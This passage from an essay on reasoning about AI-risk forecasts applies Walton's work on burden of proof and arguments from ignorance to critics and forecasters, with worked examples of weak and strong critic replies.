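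A critic's conduct can also help distinguish justified doubt from evasion. People who don't know whether a gun is loaded don't point it at their friends. A critic who says nobody knows what AI will do, but opposes even requiring companies to report serious accidents, seems to be assuming that AI is safe. They may have another reason to oppose the rule, such as its cost or a belief that it would protect large companies from competition.

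Inconsistent conduct doesn't refute an argument. In Walton's example, Alice says that nobody should smoke because it is unhealthy, while smoking a cigarette herself. Her listeners can fairly ask her to explain herself, but smoking is still unhealthy. A forecaster who expects a catastrophe by 2030 and still pays into a pension may only be insuring against being wrong.

### When forecasters evade

Forecasters can fail these tests too. A forecaster asked why AI will cause a catastrophe may just ask why it wouldn't. Walton traces this move to John Locke, who described people demanding that an opponent accept their proof or "assign a better". Alexander comes close to this when he tells doubters to name their model or accept Lindy's law, though he does argue for the law. It is also an argument from ignorance to conclude that AI will kill everyone because nobody has shown that it is safe. Walton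 (1995), in *Arguments from Ignorance*, includes the Salem witch trials among his examples of how such arguments are misused.

Both sides want the presumption in their favour. Walton (2008), in *Presumption, Burden of Proof and Lack of Evidence*, treats a presumption as something people accept provisionally to let a discussion move on, until somebody gives a good reason to reject it. Richard Whately, a nineteenth-century archbishop, gave the presumption to prevailing opinions and existing institutions such as the Church, and critics suspected him of special pleading for religion. Sceptics about AI tend to follow Whately and presume that life will go on much as before, while forecasters presume that the trend will continue. A forecaster can reasonably start with that presumption, but once a critic produces something like Naam's figures from inside OpenAI and Google, the forecaster has to argue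 that the trend carries over to real work.

Forecasters may revise their dates, but a missed date should lower their credibility. Suppose a listener trusts two forecasters equally. One gives a 70% chance that a superhuman coder will arrive within three years, and the other gives 20%. If none arrives, the listener's trust in the bolder forecaster should fall from 50% to 27%. If both repeat their figures for the next three years and again none arrives, it should fall to 12%. A forecaster evades this loss by announcing each new date as confidently as the last and never mentioning the old one. The AI Futures Project has done better by publicly grading its early predictions.

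Some forecasters also attribute every objection to bias. They may say that critics are in denial, are afraid of sounding strange or want to keep their jobs at AI companies. This is surely true of some critics, but pointing it out is the "sophisticated arguer" reply again and doesn't address anyone's argument. Knowing a lot about the subject doesn't prevent one-sided scrutiny. Yudkowsky cites research by Charles Taber and Milton Lodge, who found that politically knowledgeable people were more prone to it because they knew more that they could use against facts that didn't fit their views.

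### Two replies to one forecast

Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that AI will be able to carry out year-long research projects by the end of 2028, and a 36% chance of catastrophe by 2040 if it can. Multiplying the two gives 29%. Here is an invented reply that fails the tests:

| What the critic says | Assessment |
|---|---|
| "No exponential lasts forever." | True, but the critic has to argue that growth will stop before AI becomes dangerous |
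| "People have always predicted the end of the world." | The critic hasn't counted any cases, and could have said the same about the warning over CFCs |
| "These forecasters have read too much science fiction." | This suggests a motive but doesn't identify a mistake |
| "Nobody can know what AI will be doing in 2040." | This is a fair point if the critic also applies it to hopeful predictions |
| "So we'll be fine, and we don't need any new rules." | This is an argument from ignorance, and it contradicts the previous line. The critic gives no credence, names no evidence that would change it, and acts as though AI were safe |

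Another critic makes a better reply:

| What the critic says | Assessment |
|---|---|
| "I accept the measurements, but they come mostly from software tasks that are easy to mark." | The critic names the weak link, which is the step from tests to real research |
| "AI does much worse at messy work inside companies, so I'd say 30% for 2028, not 80%." | The critic gives a reason that others can check and says how much difference it makes. The forecaster's route to catastrophe now has a probability of 30% × 36%, or about 11% |
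| "If it takes longer than that, the chance of catastrophe by 2040 is somewhere between zero and 10%." | This adds at most 10% of the remaining 70%, so the critic's total is between 11% and 18% |
| "For the same reason, I doubt that AI will cure most diseases by 2030." | The critic applies the doubt to good news too |
| "If AI is finishing month-long projects in ordinary companies by the end of 2027, I'll go back to 80%." | The critic says what evidence would change their mind, and by when |
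| "Until then, companies should have to report serious accidents." | The critic acts as though the outcome were uncertain |

A government that accepts the better reply should still buy the precaution that costs 1.5. It should hesitate over the one that costs 7.5, because that precaution's break-even risk of 15% is within the critic's range.

The second critic could still be wrong, for example if AI turns out to need much less practical skill for research than for work in an ordinary company. The first critic could be right that nothing terrible will happen. They could also improve their opening line by explaining why growth should stop in time, for instance by arguing that companies won't be able to pay for larger data centres after 2028 and that AI will still need constant supervision then. The forecaster could then look at the companies' finances and at how much supervision AI needs now.
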